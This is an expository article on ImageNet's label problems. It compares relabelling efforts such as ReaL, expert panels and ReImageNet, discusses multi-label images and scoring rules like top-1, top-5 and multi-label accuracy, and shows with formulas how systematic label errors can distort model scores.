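Specialists need not cost more, either. Luccioni and Rolnick spent almost $10,000, or about 74 cents per image. Tsipras and colleagues paid nine workers 8 cents each to choose labels for an image, or 72 cents in total, on top of what they had already paid for label-checking. The main difficulty is finding specialists, because many more people on the internet can recognise a strawberry than a night snake. In the night snake class, 82% of the images were mislabelled.

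Later annotators ran into the same limit. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators relabel 625 of ImageNet's classes, with 20 suggested labels for each image. The researchers still left out most of the wildlife classes that require fine distinctions, because those were too hard to annotate without expert knowledge.

The same paper contains evidence that the usefulness of a list depends on its options. The researchers gave multimodal language models multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When the wrong answers were classes that another classifier often confuses with the right one, accuracy was 10–15% lower than when they were random. Given a photo of a Lhasa and the options "Lhasa", "container ship", "strawberry" and "barbershop", a model can pick the right one without knowing anything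 about dog breeds. A person can too, so a list of unrelated names would help an annotator little more than the original yes-or-no question. Tsipras and colleagues sensibly avoided this problem by using the guesses of ten classifiers, which are likely to include the classes that look most alike.

Expertise and better questions cannot settle every disagreement. The specialists in the wildlife audit judged 11.5% of the classes unclear and found that 11.9% overlapped with another class. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "meerkat" and "mongoose", although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. One of the insect specialists wrote to Luccioni and Rolnick about katydids, relatives of crickets that people in Britain call bush-crickets. The specialist could easily identify the katydids, but whether they belonged in the class "cricket" depended on how broadly ImageNet's builders had meant the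 word.

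## How the labels were checked again

Anyone who calls an ImageNet label wrong needs a better label to compare it with. Asking people about every class on every validation image would take 50 million yes-or-no questions. Some of these, such as whether a katydid is a cricket, have no answer until someone decides what the class means. Two teams produced better labels in 2020, and others followed in 2022 and 2026. All used image classifiers to reduce the number of questions, but they differed in who answered the remaining questions and whether those people could give an answer that no classifier had suggested.

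### ReaL: models propose labels and raters judge them

*Are we done with ImageNet?* introduced new labels called ReaL, for "Reassessed Labels". The candidates for each image were ImageNet's label, the first answer from each of 19 classifiers, and any other class whose score was among a classifier's 150,000 highest across the whole validation set. Dropping classes in this last group that only one classifier had suggested left about 13 candidates per image.

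To shorten the lists, they had five computer vision experts label 256 images from these candidates, then looked for a smaller group of models that suggested nearly all the labels the experts accepted. A group of six covered 97.1% of those labels and cut the average list to 7.4 labels. Only about 28% of the six models' suggestions were correct, so the raters would still have to reject most of them.

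When all six models agreed with ImageNet's label, the team kept it without having anyone look at the image. This settled 25,111 images, just over half of the set. Crowd workers judged the other 24,889. Each rater saw one image with up to eight candidate labels and answered yes, no or maybe to each, using yes or no only when at least 95% sure. The procedure combined features of the two tasks that Tsipras and colleagues compared. Raters could see the alternatives side by side, as in the label-choosing task, and could accept several names for one object, as in the label-checking task.

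Five raters did each task, and the team combined their answers with a statistical method that estimates each rater's error rate. A simple majority vote did worse. About 91% of the labels it accepted were right by the experts' standard, but it found only 72% of the labels the experts had accepted. For images that ImageNet labels as animals, the team also counted ImageNet's label as a sixth vote, because ImageNet's workers had used expert websites. ReaL is therefore not fully independent of the original animal labels, about one in eight of which wildlife specialists later rejected.

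The relabelling produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. ReaL leaves out the other 3,163 images because no candidate label survived. In a follow-up study, raters still couldn't settle many disputes between similar classes, and the team concluded that ReaL's labels for such classes are only about as good as ImageNet's. ReaL is much better at adding labels for other objects in an image, such as a tennis ball next to a whippet, than at distinguishing similar classes, such as Lhasa and Tibetan terrier.

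### Panels of expert reviewers

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues used a few experts instead of a crowd to check the labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that Shankar's team collected the predictions of 70 models on 20,000 validation images, and three experts reviewed every distinct prediction. On 1,000 of the images, five experts reviewed the answers of both models and people. The team wrote a labelling guide only after the first review, so some of their labels don't follow it.

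By 2022 the best models made so few apparent mistakes that a small group could review all of them. Vasudevan and colleagues tested a three-billion-parameter classifier, which had 89.5% top-1 accuracy, against the 2020 experts' labels, counting any correct label as a match. It scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 of these cases, none of the earlier models had given the same answer, so nobody had judged whether that answer was correct.

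A panel of five reviewed all 221. Each member voted, and where they disagreed they met and let the minority make its case before a final vote. In one photograph the model had predicted "cab" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was, searched for pictures of that city's taxis, and found the same car with the same style of number plate. In quite a few cases the outcome changed because a single reviewer noticed something the other four had missed, whereas in a crowd vote the majority would have outvoted that person.

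The panel accepted the model's answer, or found the existing label wrong, in 140 of the 221 cases. It then reviewed the remaining 536 mistakes more closely and decided that another 158 were not mistakes. The 2020 experts had already rejected at least 77 of those answers, so even expert panels overrule each other fairly often.

After the review, 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44%, were no longer counted as mistakes. In one case, the model had answered "bagel" for a photograph of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". The 298 also include answers that the panel found unclear and images with problematic labels, so the paper's summary is too strong in describing these cases as "not mistakes at all".

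The review could also do little except raise the model's score, which rose to 97.9%. The panel looked only at images the model seemed to get wrong, so nobody would have noticed if it had matched a wrong label. The reviewers also saw the model's answer and its confidence while they decided. Still, they confirmed 378 mistakes and judged about 40% of them obvious to anyone who knows the classes, such as labelling pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

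### ReImageNet: starting from the pictures

Volkov and colleagues published their relabelling, ReImageNet, in August 2026. The team recruited and trained seven annotators, who worked through all 50,000 images instead of judging lists of suggested labels. The annotators were aged 16 to 50 and included geology specialists and dog and car enthusiasts, but no wildlife experts. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project.

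The team sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes. Half of the groups had seven or fewer classes. Each annotator was given whole groups, so someone labelling a Lhasa was more likely to have just studied the other terriers. Where possible, the team gave annotators groups they already knew about.

Before labelling anything, annotators looked through the pictures in each class and wrote a working definition in a shared table. ImageNet's workers had started from a definition and checked pictures against it. WordNet's definition of the class "ear, spike", for example, refers to spikes of grain, but most of the pictures show corn on the cob. In such cases the team preferred to change the name or definition of the class rather than discard its images.

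How a class is defined affects which labels count as wrong. When Kisel and colleagues tested models on the weasel family, they renamed "black-footed ferret" as "domestic ferret", which cut the number of wrong validation labels in that class from 49 to about ten. The 2022 panel similarly used the validation images to decide what a class included. Defining a class by its images is fair to a classifier that learned the class only from ImageNet's pictures, but less fair to a language model that has to answer with the original name. It also removes some of ImageNet's errors only by redefining the class.

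For each image, annotators drew a box around every relevant object and named its class. Some objects have more than one class, such as a woollen cardigan, which is both "cardigan" and "wool". The boxes show which label belongs to which object, something Tsipras and colleagues had to infer from the pattern of workers' answers.

The software showed annotators up to five boxes from an object detector and a list of OpenCLIP's 20 most likely classes, with example pictures of each. Annotators could ignore both and choose any of the 1,000 classes, or mark an object as "not sure". To check quality, the team gave several annotators the same images without telling them and compared the results.

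The annotators could also look things up. One photograph had the label "Saharan horned viper", a snake that most people can't tell from a sidewinder, which has its own class. The annotators used a reverse image search to trace the picture to a wildlife biologist based in Utah, and changed the label to "sidewinder". Nine crowd workers voting from the picture alone could not have found that out.

### Tiny objects, toys and reflections

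Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the rules in advance, based on earlier research on ImageNet's faults, but that research wasn't enough and they had to change the rules several times during the work.

The first rule was to label every visible object that belonged to one of the classes. In a picture of a balloon, this included a distant minivan and one of its wheels, which annotators could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings. Two careful people could label the same picture differently because one had looked harder. The new rule was to label the objects that stand out within about five seconds of first looking at the image. People still differ in what they notice first, but they no longer have to decide how long to keep searching.

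Annotators asked whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and any answer had to work for other classes too. A rule against toys and models would have left the "triceratops" class empty, because no photograph of a living triceratops exists. The team decided to label such objects and to tag any toy, drawing, sculpture or other imitation as a "rendition".

They handled reflections the same way. In a photograph of a barbershop, the television is visible only in the mirror, so it gets the label "television" and a "reflection" tag. Anyone who thinks a reflected television shouldn't count can use the tag to exclude it. Other tags mark objects that a person can identify only by reading text, and groups of five or more similar objects that share one box.

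Instructions for crowdsourced labelling are difficult to change because, as Volkov and colleagues point out, they have to be complete before the work begins. Changing them midway also makes the labels inconsistent, since images from the early months followed the old rules. This is one reason ReImageNet has more images with several labels than any earlier relabelling.

The team therefore started a second pass, in which annotators recheck the images using the final rules. This pass was still under way when the paper appeared, but the team expected only minor refinements. ReImageNet also covers only the validation set. Its class names and definitions come from validation images and may not fit the training images, which differ in some classes.

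### GPT-4o as a second opinion

In an earlier stage of the same project, Kisel and colleagues relabelled 625 classes. On 2,972 images, the new labels did not include ImageNet's. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from 2024, to list every ImageNet class in each of these images, and sent the images back to the annotators for a second pass.

For each image, the annotators saw GPT-4o's answer, the first-pass labels, ImageNet's label and the prediction of another model, in random order and without knowing which was which. On about half of the images, GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the first pass. The annotators settled these disputes as follows (some of the figures come from subtracting the paper's percentages):

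| Decision in the second pass | First pass gave one label | First pass gave several |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the first-pass labels with GPT-4o's answer | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined GPT-4o's answer with first-pass labels | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept first-pass labels and did not add GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in about half of the disputes. Volkov and colleagues write that in the other half the annotators had been right and the model wrong. That is roughly true of images with several labels, but for images given one label in the first pass, the annotators kept that label without adding GPT-4o's answer in only 31% of disputes.

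These percentages cover only the images on which the annotators had overruled ImageNet and GPT-4o then disagreed with the annotators. The second pass found the first-pass labels completely wrong on about 550 images, which is 2% of the images in the project but nearly a fifth of those on which the annotators had overruled ImageNet. Replacement labels therefore need checking too, even when they come from trained annotators.

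It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-4o. The annotators were seeing the images for a second time, and Kisel and colleagues had no comparison group that looked again without the model's answer. Some corrections didn't come from GPT-4o, since the annotators sometimes rejected both answers.

Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model working alone beats crowd workers with little training, and that trained people working with a model beat both. The second claim is plausible, but the case study tested neither, because it included no crowd workers and no independent set of correct answers.

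Newer models cannot yet check the labels alone. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether ImageNet's labels were correct, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On 292 random validation images, the two models caught 47% of the labels that are wrong according to ReImageNet, and 68% of the labels they rejected were wrong. These figures are rough because the sample contained only about 32 wrong labels, and requiring both models to agree lowers the share they caught. On images that many classifiers get wrong, they caught 68% of the wrong labels.

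### How far ReaL and ReImageNet agree

ReaL and ReImageNet cover the same images, so it's possible to check one against the other. Guo did this for 48,912 images, leaving out those on which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure. The table shows whether ImageNet's original label is right according to each:

| | Right according to ReaL | Wrong according to ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| **Right according to ReImageNet** | 39,054 | 4,448 |
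| **Wrong according to ReImageNet** | 2,402 | 3,008 |

They agree on 86% of the images, but that figure is flattering, because most labels are right by either standard. If each had rejected the same number of labels as it did, but at random, they would still have agreed on 77%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.860 - 0.771}{1 - 0.771} \approx 0.39$$

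where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more than chance. Of the 9,858 labels that are wrong by at least one standard, only 31% are wrong by both.

Many of the disagreements probably come from the labelling rules rather than from what people saw. ReaL's raters had to be 95% sure to answer yes, and Guo counts the original label as wrong on every image where the raters accepted no label. ReImageNet's annotators found an object from the 1,000 classes in most of those images. They also rewrote class definitions to fit the pictures, which makes some labels correct that were wrong under the old definitions.

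Volkov and colleagues provide some evidence about which labels are better. They took images to which an earlier relabelling had given a single label that contradicts ImageNet's, and measured how often models matched that label and how often they matched ReImageNet's. For GPT-5.4 the results were:

| Earlier relabelling | Images | Matches the earlier label | Matches ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL (crowd raters) | 3,583 | 37.5% | 58.4% |
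| Shankar and colleagues (experts) | 388 | 63.7% | 62.1% |

By this test, the experts' labels from 2020 are about as good as ReImageNet's, while ReaL's are clearly worse. ReImageNet often gives an image several labels, which makes them easier to match, but this gave it no advantage over the experts' labels.

For now, the safest labels are those on which the two relabellings agree. When testing a human annotator, Guo took the questions with known answers only from images that were right by both standards or wrong by both.

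### The circularity objection

Using GPT-5.4 to compare sets of labels may be circular, because the labels are meant for grading models such as GPT-5.4. The way the labels were made may also be circular. If classifiers helped to choose them, a model may score well either because it recognises objects well or because it resembles those classifiers.

This can happen when correct labels go missing. ReaL's raters could accept only labels on their lists. If no model had suggested "tennis ball" for the photograph of the whippet, ReaL would not include it, and a later model that answered "tennis ball" would be marked wrong. The 97.1% coverage doesn't rule this out, because the experts behind that figure chose from lists that the original 19 models had made. It measures how much of the 19 models' suggestions six models missed, and doesn't account for labels that all 19 missed.

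The 2022 panel's findings suggest that correct labels can still be missing after a review. Experts had already reviewed the answers of 70 models, but one new model gave 221 answers that had not been reviewed, and the panel found the model right, or the existing label wrong, on 63% of them. Reviewing new answers adds the missing labels, but it favours whichever model gets the review. Vasudevan and colleagues therefore also published a set of 68 images on which top models had made obvious mistakes, and tried to list every correct label in advance.

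Errors that the models share with ImageNet's labels can also survive the check, and these errors matter most for misalignment. All six models that made ReaL's final lists had trained on ImageNet's labels. If they had all learned to label a kayak a "canoe", their predictions would have matched ImageNet's wrong label, and the image would have gone into the half that no person checked.

Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that model predictions may also nudge annotators towards certain labels, even when the annotators don't know which model made them. They warn more generally that judging labels by whether models agree could build the biases of today's models into the benchmark.

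Parts of this objection have good answers. People rejected most of what the models suggested for ReaL, and Kisel and colleagues' annotators rejected GPT-4o's answer in almost half of the disputes. ImageNet's original procedure also depended on a machine's suggestion, since a search engine proposed the only label the workers saw. Using suggestions from several models gives any one machine less influence. The evidence that ImageNet has many wrong labels doesn't depend on classifiers, because the wildlife specialists found plenty by checking the labels directly.

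Guo tested for steering by hiding the model-suggested options from the two AI judges, and the judges' results changed little. This suggests that the options did not steer the AI judges much, but people may behave differently. The new labels also raised the scores of multimodal language models more than those of the models most like OpenCLIP, which should have gained the most if OpenCLIP's suggestions had strongly biased ReImageNet. This is only weak evidence against such a bias, because the multimodal models also had more room to improve.

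The objection is strongest against ReaL, which could not add a label that no model had proposed and left half of the images without human review. It is weaker against ReImageNet, whose annotators looked at every image and could choose any class. But ReImageNet's second pass relies on models more than the first did. It replaces OpenCLIP's suggestions with those of multimodal language models, which appear as dashed boxes that an annotator can accept with a click. If multimodal language models then score higher on the finished labels, some of the gain could come from annotators accepting the models' suggestions. Hiding the suggestions on a random sample of images would show how large this effect is.

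## Images with more than one correct label

A multi-label image is one for which more than one class in the dataset is correct. Every relabelling gave many of ImageNet's images more than one label. One validation photograph, for example, has the ImageNet label "computer mouse". Volkov and colleagues kept that label and added seven others: desk, computer keyboard, space bar, cellular telephone, window shade, sweatshirt and T-shirt. Under the top-1 rule, any of those seven answers counts as wrong.

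### Is there one right answer?

That depends on why several labels fit:

| Why several labels fit | Example | Is there one right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The image shows separate objects | Someone in a sweatshirt next to a car | No, unless the question asks for the main object |
| One object is part of another | A car and its wheel | No, both are there, though most people would say "car" |
| One thing has two names | A laptop, or notebook computer | There is one object, and either name is right |
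| One class includes another | An agaric, which is a kind of mushroom | Both are true, but "agaric" says more |
| One thing is of two kinds | A woollen cardigan, which fits both "cardigan" and "wool" | No, one label names the garment and the other the material |

When two classes name the same thing, the best solution is to merge them or accept either label. Vasudevan and colleagues merged classes that overlap or contain one another. When one class contains another, an evaluator could require the narrower label, but the broader one is still correct.

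Asking for the main object would settle some of the other cases, but people don't always agree on what it is. Size is a poor guide. In one of Volkov and colleagues' examples, a hockey puck is small but immediately draws attention, while in another, a doormat fills most of the picture but doesn't stand out. Their annotators could use the tag "dominant" for objects that stand out, and they did so in 668 multi-label images. All the dominant objects had the same label in only 323 of these.

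Another problem is that some images don't show enough to determine the correct label. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph of a shore that could belong to a lake or to the sea, and ImageNet has a class for each. The experts accepted several labels for such images, which is fair to the models, although only one of the labels is true.

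### What several objects do to top-1 accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues annotated a sample of 10,000 images and found two or more objects in 2,156 of them. They counted two labels as different objects whenever both could be true at once, so a car and its wheel count as two objects. A laptop that some workers called a notebook counts as one object, because workers had to pick one name per object.

On 650 of the 2,156 multi-object images (about 30%), most workers chose something other than the ImageNet label as the main object, so a rule that a model must name the main object would contradict ImageNet's label on those images. In their own review, Shankar and colleagues found a wedding photograph with a groom, a suit and a gown in the foreground, which ImageNet labels "picket fence" because of the fence behind them. Models still match the ImageNet label on the 650 images much more often than they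 would by picking one of the objects at random.

All the models that Tsipras and colleagues tested had top-1 accuracy about 10 points lower on multi-object images than overall. Since these images make up about a fifth of the sample, they lower a model's total score by roughly two points. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers counted an answer as correct if it named any object in the image.

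This way of scoring is called multi-label accuracy. If image *i* has a set of correct labels *L<sub>i</sub>*, and the model's first answer is *c<sub>i1</sub>*, then

$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[c_{i1} \in L_i]$$

where *N* is the number of images and the bracketed term counts 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it is not.

Models probably recognise the objects in crowded images but often name one that ImageNet didn't record, though this doesn't fully explain their scores. An image with six correct labels gives a model more ways to be right than an image with one, but Volkov and colleagues found no corresponding rise in accuracy. EVA-02 scored 91.5% on images with one label, 90.7% on those with two, and 92.3% on those with six or more. They think that crowded scenes with many small objects are harder, which cancels out the advantage of having more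 correct answers. If so, similar scores on simple and crowded images don't mean that the model recognises objects equally well in both.

### Why the estimates range from 15% to 33%

Later relabellings give very different estimates of how many images have several labels. The last column shows how one model, EVA-02, scores on each set of labels, according to Volkov and colleagues:

| Relabelling | Images | Multi-label images | EVA-02's multi-label accuracy |
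|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 50,000 | 14.9% | 91.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 96.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | 84.7% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 33.3% | 91.4% |

The spread arose mainly because the teams differed in which objects they had a chance to notice. For example, an annotator who sees only the fountain in a photograph will give it one label, while an annotator who zooms in and also sees someone's T-shirt and sock will give it three.

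ReaL could give an image several labels only if people checked it, and they checked half of the images. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that about 29% of the checked images have several objects or synonymous labels. The 14.9% figure is lower because it divides nearly the same count by twice as many images. ReaL's labels also seem to omit some objects in the checked images. They include a car wheel for only 40% of convertibles, although most photographs of a convertible presumably show at least one wheel.

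Shankar and colleagues considered a label for an image only if it was the top prediction of at least one of 72 models. Models' top predictions are more likely to name large objects than small ones. On ReImageNet's multi-label images, the top prediction matches the largest labelled object 50–59% of the time and the fifth largest only 8–10%. A small object, such as a sock in the corner of a photograph, would therefore rarely have been reviewed. Tsipras and colleagues used the top five predictions from each of ten models, which makes smaller objects more likely to be considered, but most of the workers still had to agree that the image contained more than one object.

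Volkov and colleagues attribute ReImageNet's higher figure to their early rule of labelling every visible object. Single objects that fit two labels, such as woollen cardigans, explain little of the difference. The extra labels all belong to the same box in only about 900 of the 16,666 multi-label images, or 5%.

Papers also give different figures for the same study. Shankar and colleagues report 18.2%, or "about 20%" in their introduction, while Volkov and colleagues get 18.3% from the published labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) cites Shankar and colleagues for 30.0%, based on 1,000 images.

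The 30.0% probably comes from the 1,000 validation images on which Shankar's team also reviewed people's answers. That later review also covered 1,000 images from a newer test set, and the team added labels to 531 of the 2,000 images. If this explanation is right, the same experts went from 18% to 30% mostly by considering more answers and knowing the classes better.

The rate of multi-label images depends on how long people look and how small an object they count, so there is no single true rate. A fair estimate is that between a fifth and a third of ImageNet's validation images have more than one correct label, and that 15% is too low.

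The accuracy column shows that having more labels per image doesn't always raise a model's score. EVA-02 scores almost 12 points higher on the labels from Shankar and colleagues than on those from Tsipras and colleagues, although the second set has more images with multiple labels. Its top-1 accuracy on the two samples is nearly the same, so the images don't explain the gap. Mistakes in the new labels probably matter more. Shankar's team consulted a dog expert, while workers in the other study often had to guess a dog's breed.

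The scoring rules vary too. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* follows Shankar and colleagues' advice to leave out problematic images and average the per-class accuracies. It also counts an answer as correct if the experts found it unclear. Two papers can therefore report different "multi-label accuracies" for the same model on the same images.

### How top-5 and multi-label accuracy forgive too much

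Top-5 accuracy can reward models that confuse similar classes, such as the whippet and the Italian greyhound. Shankar and colleagues point out that ImageNet has exactly five classes of turtle, so a model can list all five for any turtle and always be marked correct.

Multi-label accuracy avoids this problem but has another. Imagine two photographs, one of a box turtle alone and one of a box turtle next to a tennis ball. Model A knows its turtles. It answers "box turtle" first for both photographs and "tennis ball" second for the one with the ball. Model B can't tell turtles apart. For the first photograph it lists all five kinds, starting with "mud turtle". For the second it answers "tennis ball", followed by four kinds of turtle that happen to include the right one. Out of two photographs, they get this many right:

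| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1, if ImageNet labels the second photograph "box turtle" | 2 | 0 |
| Top-1, if ImageNet labels the second photograph "tennis ball" | 1 | 1 |
| Top-5, with either label | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-label | 2 | 1 |

Top-5 accuracy does not show any difference between the models. Multi-label accuracy shows the difference in the first photograph but not in the second, where Model B is marked correct for naming the easy object. How well top-1 accuracy shows the difference depends on which search found the second photograph.

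Tsipras and colleagues examined images that a model got right only by top-5 accuracy, meaning that its first answer didn't match ImageNet's label but one of its next four did. For the more recent models they tested, the first answer named a different object in the picture in only about 20% of these cases. Most of the rest were presumably confusions between similar classes, which top-5 accuracy was not designed to allow for.

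Shankar and colleagues tested 72 models and found that multi-label accuracy was typically 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5. By their labels, top-5 accuracy therefore overstates performance by almost as much as top-1 understates it. The 8.9-point gap is much larger than the drop of about two points that the other study attributed to multi-object images, probably because the experts also accepted alternative names for the same object and answers that were right where ImageNet's label was wrong.

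Anzaku and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, in which a model gives as many answers as the image has correct labels. Given two answers for the turtle with the tennis ball, Model A gets both right, while Model B gets the ball but misses the turtle if its second answer is "mud turtle". The rule works only if the list of labels is complete, and the model must be given the number of correct labels, which nobody could supply for a new photograph. They intend the rule for diagnosing models, not for practical use.

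Models that learned from one label per image can still recognise several objects at once, so it may be fair to ask them for a second object. Anzaku and colleagues tested whether such models recognise the objects or just guess them from context, such as guessing a keyboard because there is a monitor. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed two to nine of them at random on a black background, and the models could still recognise several. *Are we done with ImageNet?* found that models' second and third answers were much less accurate than their first, but that models with better first answers also had better later ones. The paper therefore kept the simpler rule of checking only the first answer.

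### Scoring one object at a time

ReImageNet has a box around each object, which allows a strict score with one right object per picture. Volkov and colleagues expand each box in all four directions as far as possible without touching another box, and call the results ExCrops. From the photograph of the turtle and the ball, they would get one picture of each, and Model B would have to name the turtle.

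The expanded crops cover 82% of the original image on average, so they keep much of the background. (Models do far worse on tight crops, which remove most of it.) The scores are still well below those on whole images, where any correct label counts:

| Model | Whole images | Single-object crops | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 77.8% | −13.6 |
| EffNet-L2 | 90.5% | 77.3% | −13.3 |
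| SigLIP2-g | 89.0% | 78.9% | −10.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | −9.6 |

SigLIP2-g, which learned from captioned web images, scores below EVA-02 on whole images but about a point above it on the crops. Removing the choice of which object to name causes only part of the drop, because the crops also include small background objects that a model would rarely have named first, and they change the framing of the picture.

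A bigger limitation of the method is that Volkov and colleagues start by excluding any box that overlaps another, which leaves 38,628 of 96,051 boxes. A wheel lies inside the box around its car, and a space bar inside the box around its keyboard, so neither the part nor the whole gets a crop. Single-object crops therefore make strict scoring possible again for objects that stand apart, but not for parts and wholes. Cropping also doesn't settle whether a woollen cardigan, which has only one box, should be labelled "cardigan" or "wool".

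### The case for cluttered images

Tsipras and colleagues report that Russakovsky and colleagues considered the clutter in these images desirable, because it suggests that the dataset reflects real-world conditions. People's photographs do contain desks covered in objects and dogs with tennis balls. A benchmark without such images would be easier to score, but good results on it would be weaker evidence of how well a model handles ordinary pictures.

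This is a good reason to keep the images, but it doesn't justify giving each of them only one label. A person can recognise the objects on a real desk without guessing that "computer mouse" counts as correct and "desk" as a mistake. Some of ImageNet's classes regularly appear together, such as suits with ties and keyboards with space bars. ReaL's labels include a monitor for 87% of images of desktop computers. Even a tidy photograph of a desktop computer will usually have several correct labels, because its parts and accessories have their own classes.

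## Wrong labels and what they do to scores

The label "computer mouse" is correct but incomplete for a photograph of a crowded desk. Other ImageNet labels are wrong. One validation image labelled "pier", for example, shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. How much harm wrong labels do depends on how many there are and on whether models make the same mistakes.

A random label error has nothing to do with what the picture shows. If someone labels a suspension bridge "pier" because they clicked in the wrong place, they could just as easily have labelled it "strawberry". A systematic error follows a pattern that a model can learn. Suspension bridges and piers both stretch out over water, so people, search engines and classifiers may all confuse them.

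Guo's results show that most of ImageNet's label errors are systematic rather than random. Guo tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, and at least one of them predicted the same wrong label for about 79% of the mislabelled validation images. If those labels were random picks from the other 999 classes, the 66 models would match at most 6.6% of them (66/999) on average, even if they all gave different answers. The models need not have learned these errors from the training labels.

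### How many labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten well-known datasets, including ImageNet's validation set. Checking every image by hand would have cost too much, so they first used software to find suspicious labels. Their method, confident learning, starts from a classifier that gives each image a probability for every class. For ImageNet they used ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network.

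The software first works out how confident the classifier usually is about each class. For class *j*, it takes all the images with that label and averages the probability that the classifier gives to *j*:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j}\hat{p}(j; x)$$

where *X<sub>j</sub>* is the set of images labelled *j*. This average is the threshold for the class. Suppose it is 0.9 for "tiger". An image labelled "tiger cat" to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.95 for "tiger" then counts as a probable tiger. A separate threshold for each class helps because classifiers are less sure about some classes than others, and a single cut-off would miss most of the errors in the difficult ones.

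Counting such images for every pair of classes gives an estimate of the total number of wrong labels. The software then scores each image by taking the probability of its recorded label and subtracting the highest probability of any other class. It flags the images with the lowest scores, as many as the estimated number of wrong labels.

It flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each one, next to example pictures of the recorded class and of the class that the software proposed. They said whether the image showed the first, the second, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error unless at least three of the five chose the recorded label alone. That left 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of "at least 6%":

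| What most workers chose | Images |
|---|---|
| The proposed label | 1,428 |
| Both labels | 597 |
| Neither label | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

The 597 images that show both classes have incomplete labels, not wrong ones. Without them the figure drops to 4.6%.

But the software also misses many errors. If a classifier has learned to label pet ferrets "black-footed ferrets", it will give that wrong label a high probability, and the software won't flag it. To estimate how many errors the software had missed, three experts (Northcutt and colleagues, helped by an experienced data labeller) reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from almost every class. They spent 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' five, and looked up classes they didn't know. They found a problem with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since nearly nine in ten images are unflagged,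 they concluded that the true error rate is closer to 20%.

This figure also includes images that show both classes, which make up more than half of the problems among the unflagged images. Without them, the experts rejected the label on about 28% of flagged and 7% of unflagged images, or roughly 9% of the validation set. The software had failed to flag about two thirds of these images.

In ReImageNet, the relabelling by trained annotators, Volkov and colleagues put the share of wrong labels slightly higher, at about 12%. The wrong labels are on 4,150 images (8.3%) in which the annotators found objects from the 1,000 classes but not the one in the label, and another 1,886 (3.8%) in which they found nothing from those classes. ImageNet has no class for compact cameras, for example, so a photograph of one by itself has no correct label.

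Guo gets 11.1% from the same annotations by leaving out images the annotators were unsure about. ReaL's labels give 15.7%, mainly because its raters accepted none of the suggested classes for 6% of the images. A reasonable estimate is that about one label in ten is wrong, and an estimate of 6% is too low.

### A formula for the score

Suppose each image has one right answer at most. Let *e* be the share of images with wrong labels, *a* a model's accuracy on the correctly labelled images, and *q* the share of mislabelled images on which it repeats the wrong label. Its score is then

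$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,q$$

If *r* is the share of mislabelled images on which the model gives the right answer, the share of all images on which it is really right is

$$A = (1-e)\,a + e\,r$$

Subtracting *A* from *S* gives *e*(*q* − *r*). The score is too high if a model repeats wrong labels more often than it corrects them, and too low if it corrects them more often.

Here are two invented models on a benchmark with 12% wrong labels:

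| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled images (*a*) | 90% | 89% |
| Repeats the wrong label (*q*) | 10% | 50% |
| Right on mislabelled images (*r*) | 60% | 30% |
| Score | 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.10 = 80.4% | 0.88 × 0.89 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 84.3% |
| Really right | 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.60 = 86.4% | 0.88 × 0.89 + 0.12 × 0.30 = 81.9% |

Model A is better on both kinds of image and still scores almost four points lower.

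Random errors can't do this. No model can predict them, so *q* is close to zero and the second term nearly disappears. Model A would score 79.2% and Model B 78.3%, which keeps them in the right order. With systematic errors, the order changes once Model B's advantage in *q* is large enough to make up for its disadvantage in *a*:

$$e\,(q_B - q_A) > (1-e)\,(a_A - a_B)$$

At 12% wrong labels, it takes about 7.3 points of *q* to cancel one point of *a*.

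Some errors with a pattern are also fairly harmless. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) considers errors that depend only on an object's true class, so that every photograph of a whippet has the same chance of being labelled an Italian greyhound. It proves that the classifier with the highest possible score on the faulty labels also has the highest possible accuracy on the correct ones, as long as the most common label for each class is still the correct one.

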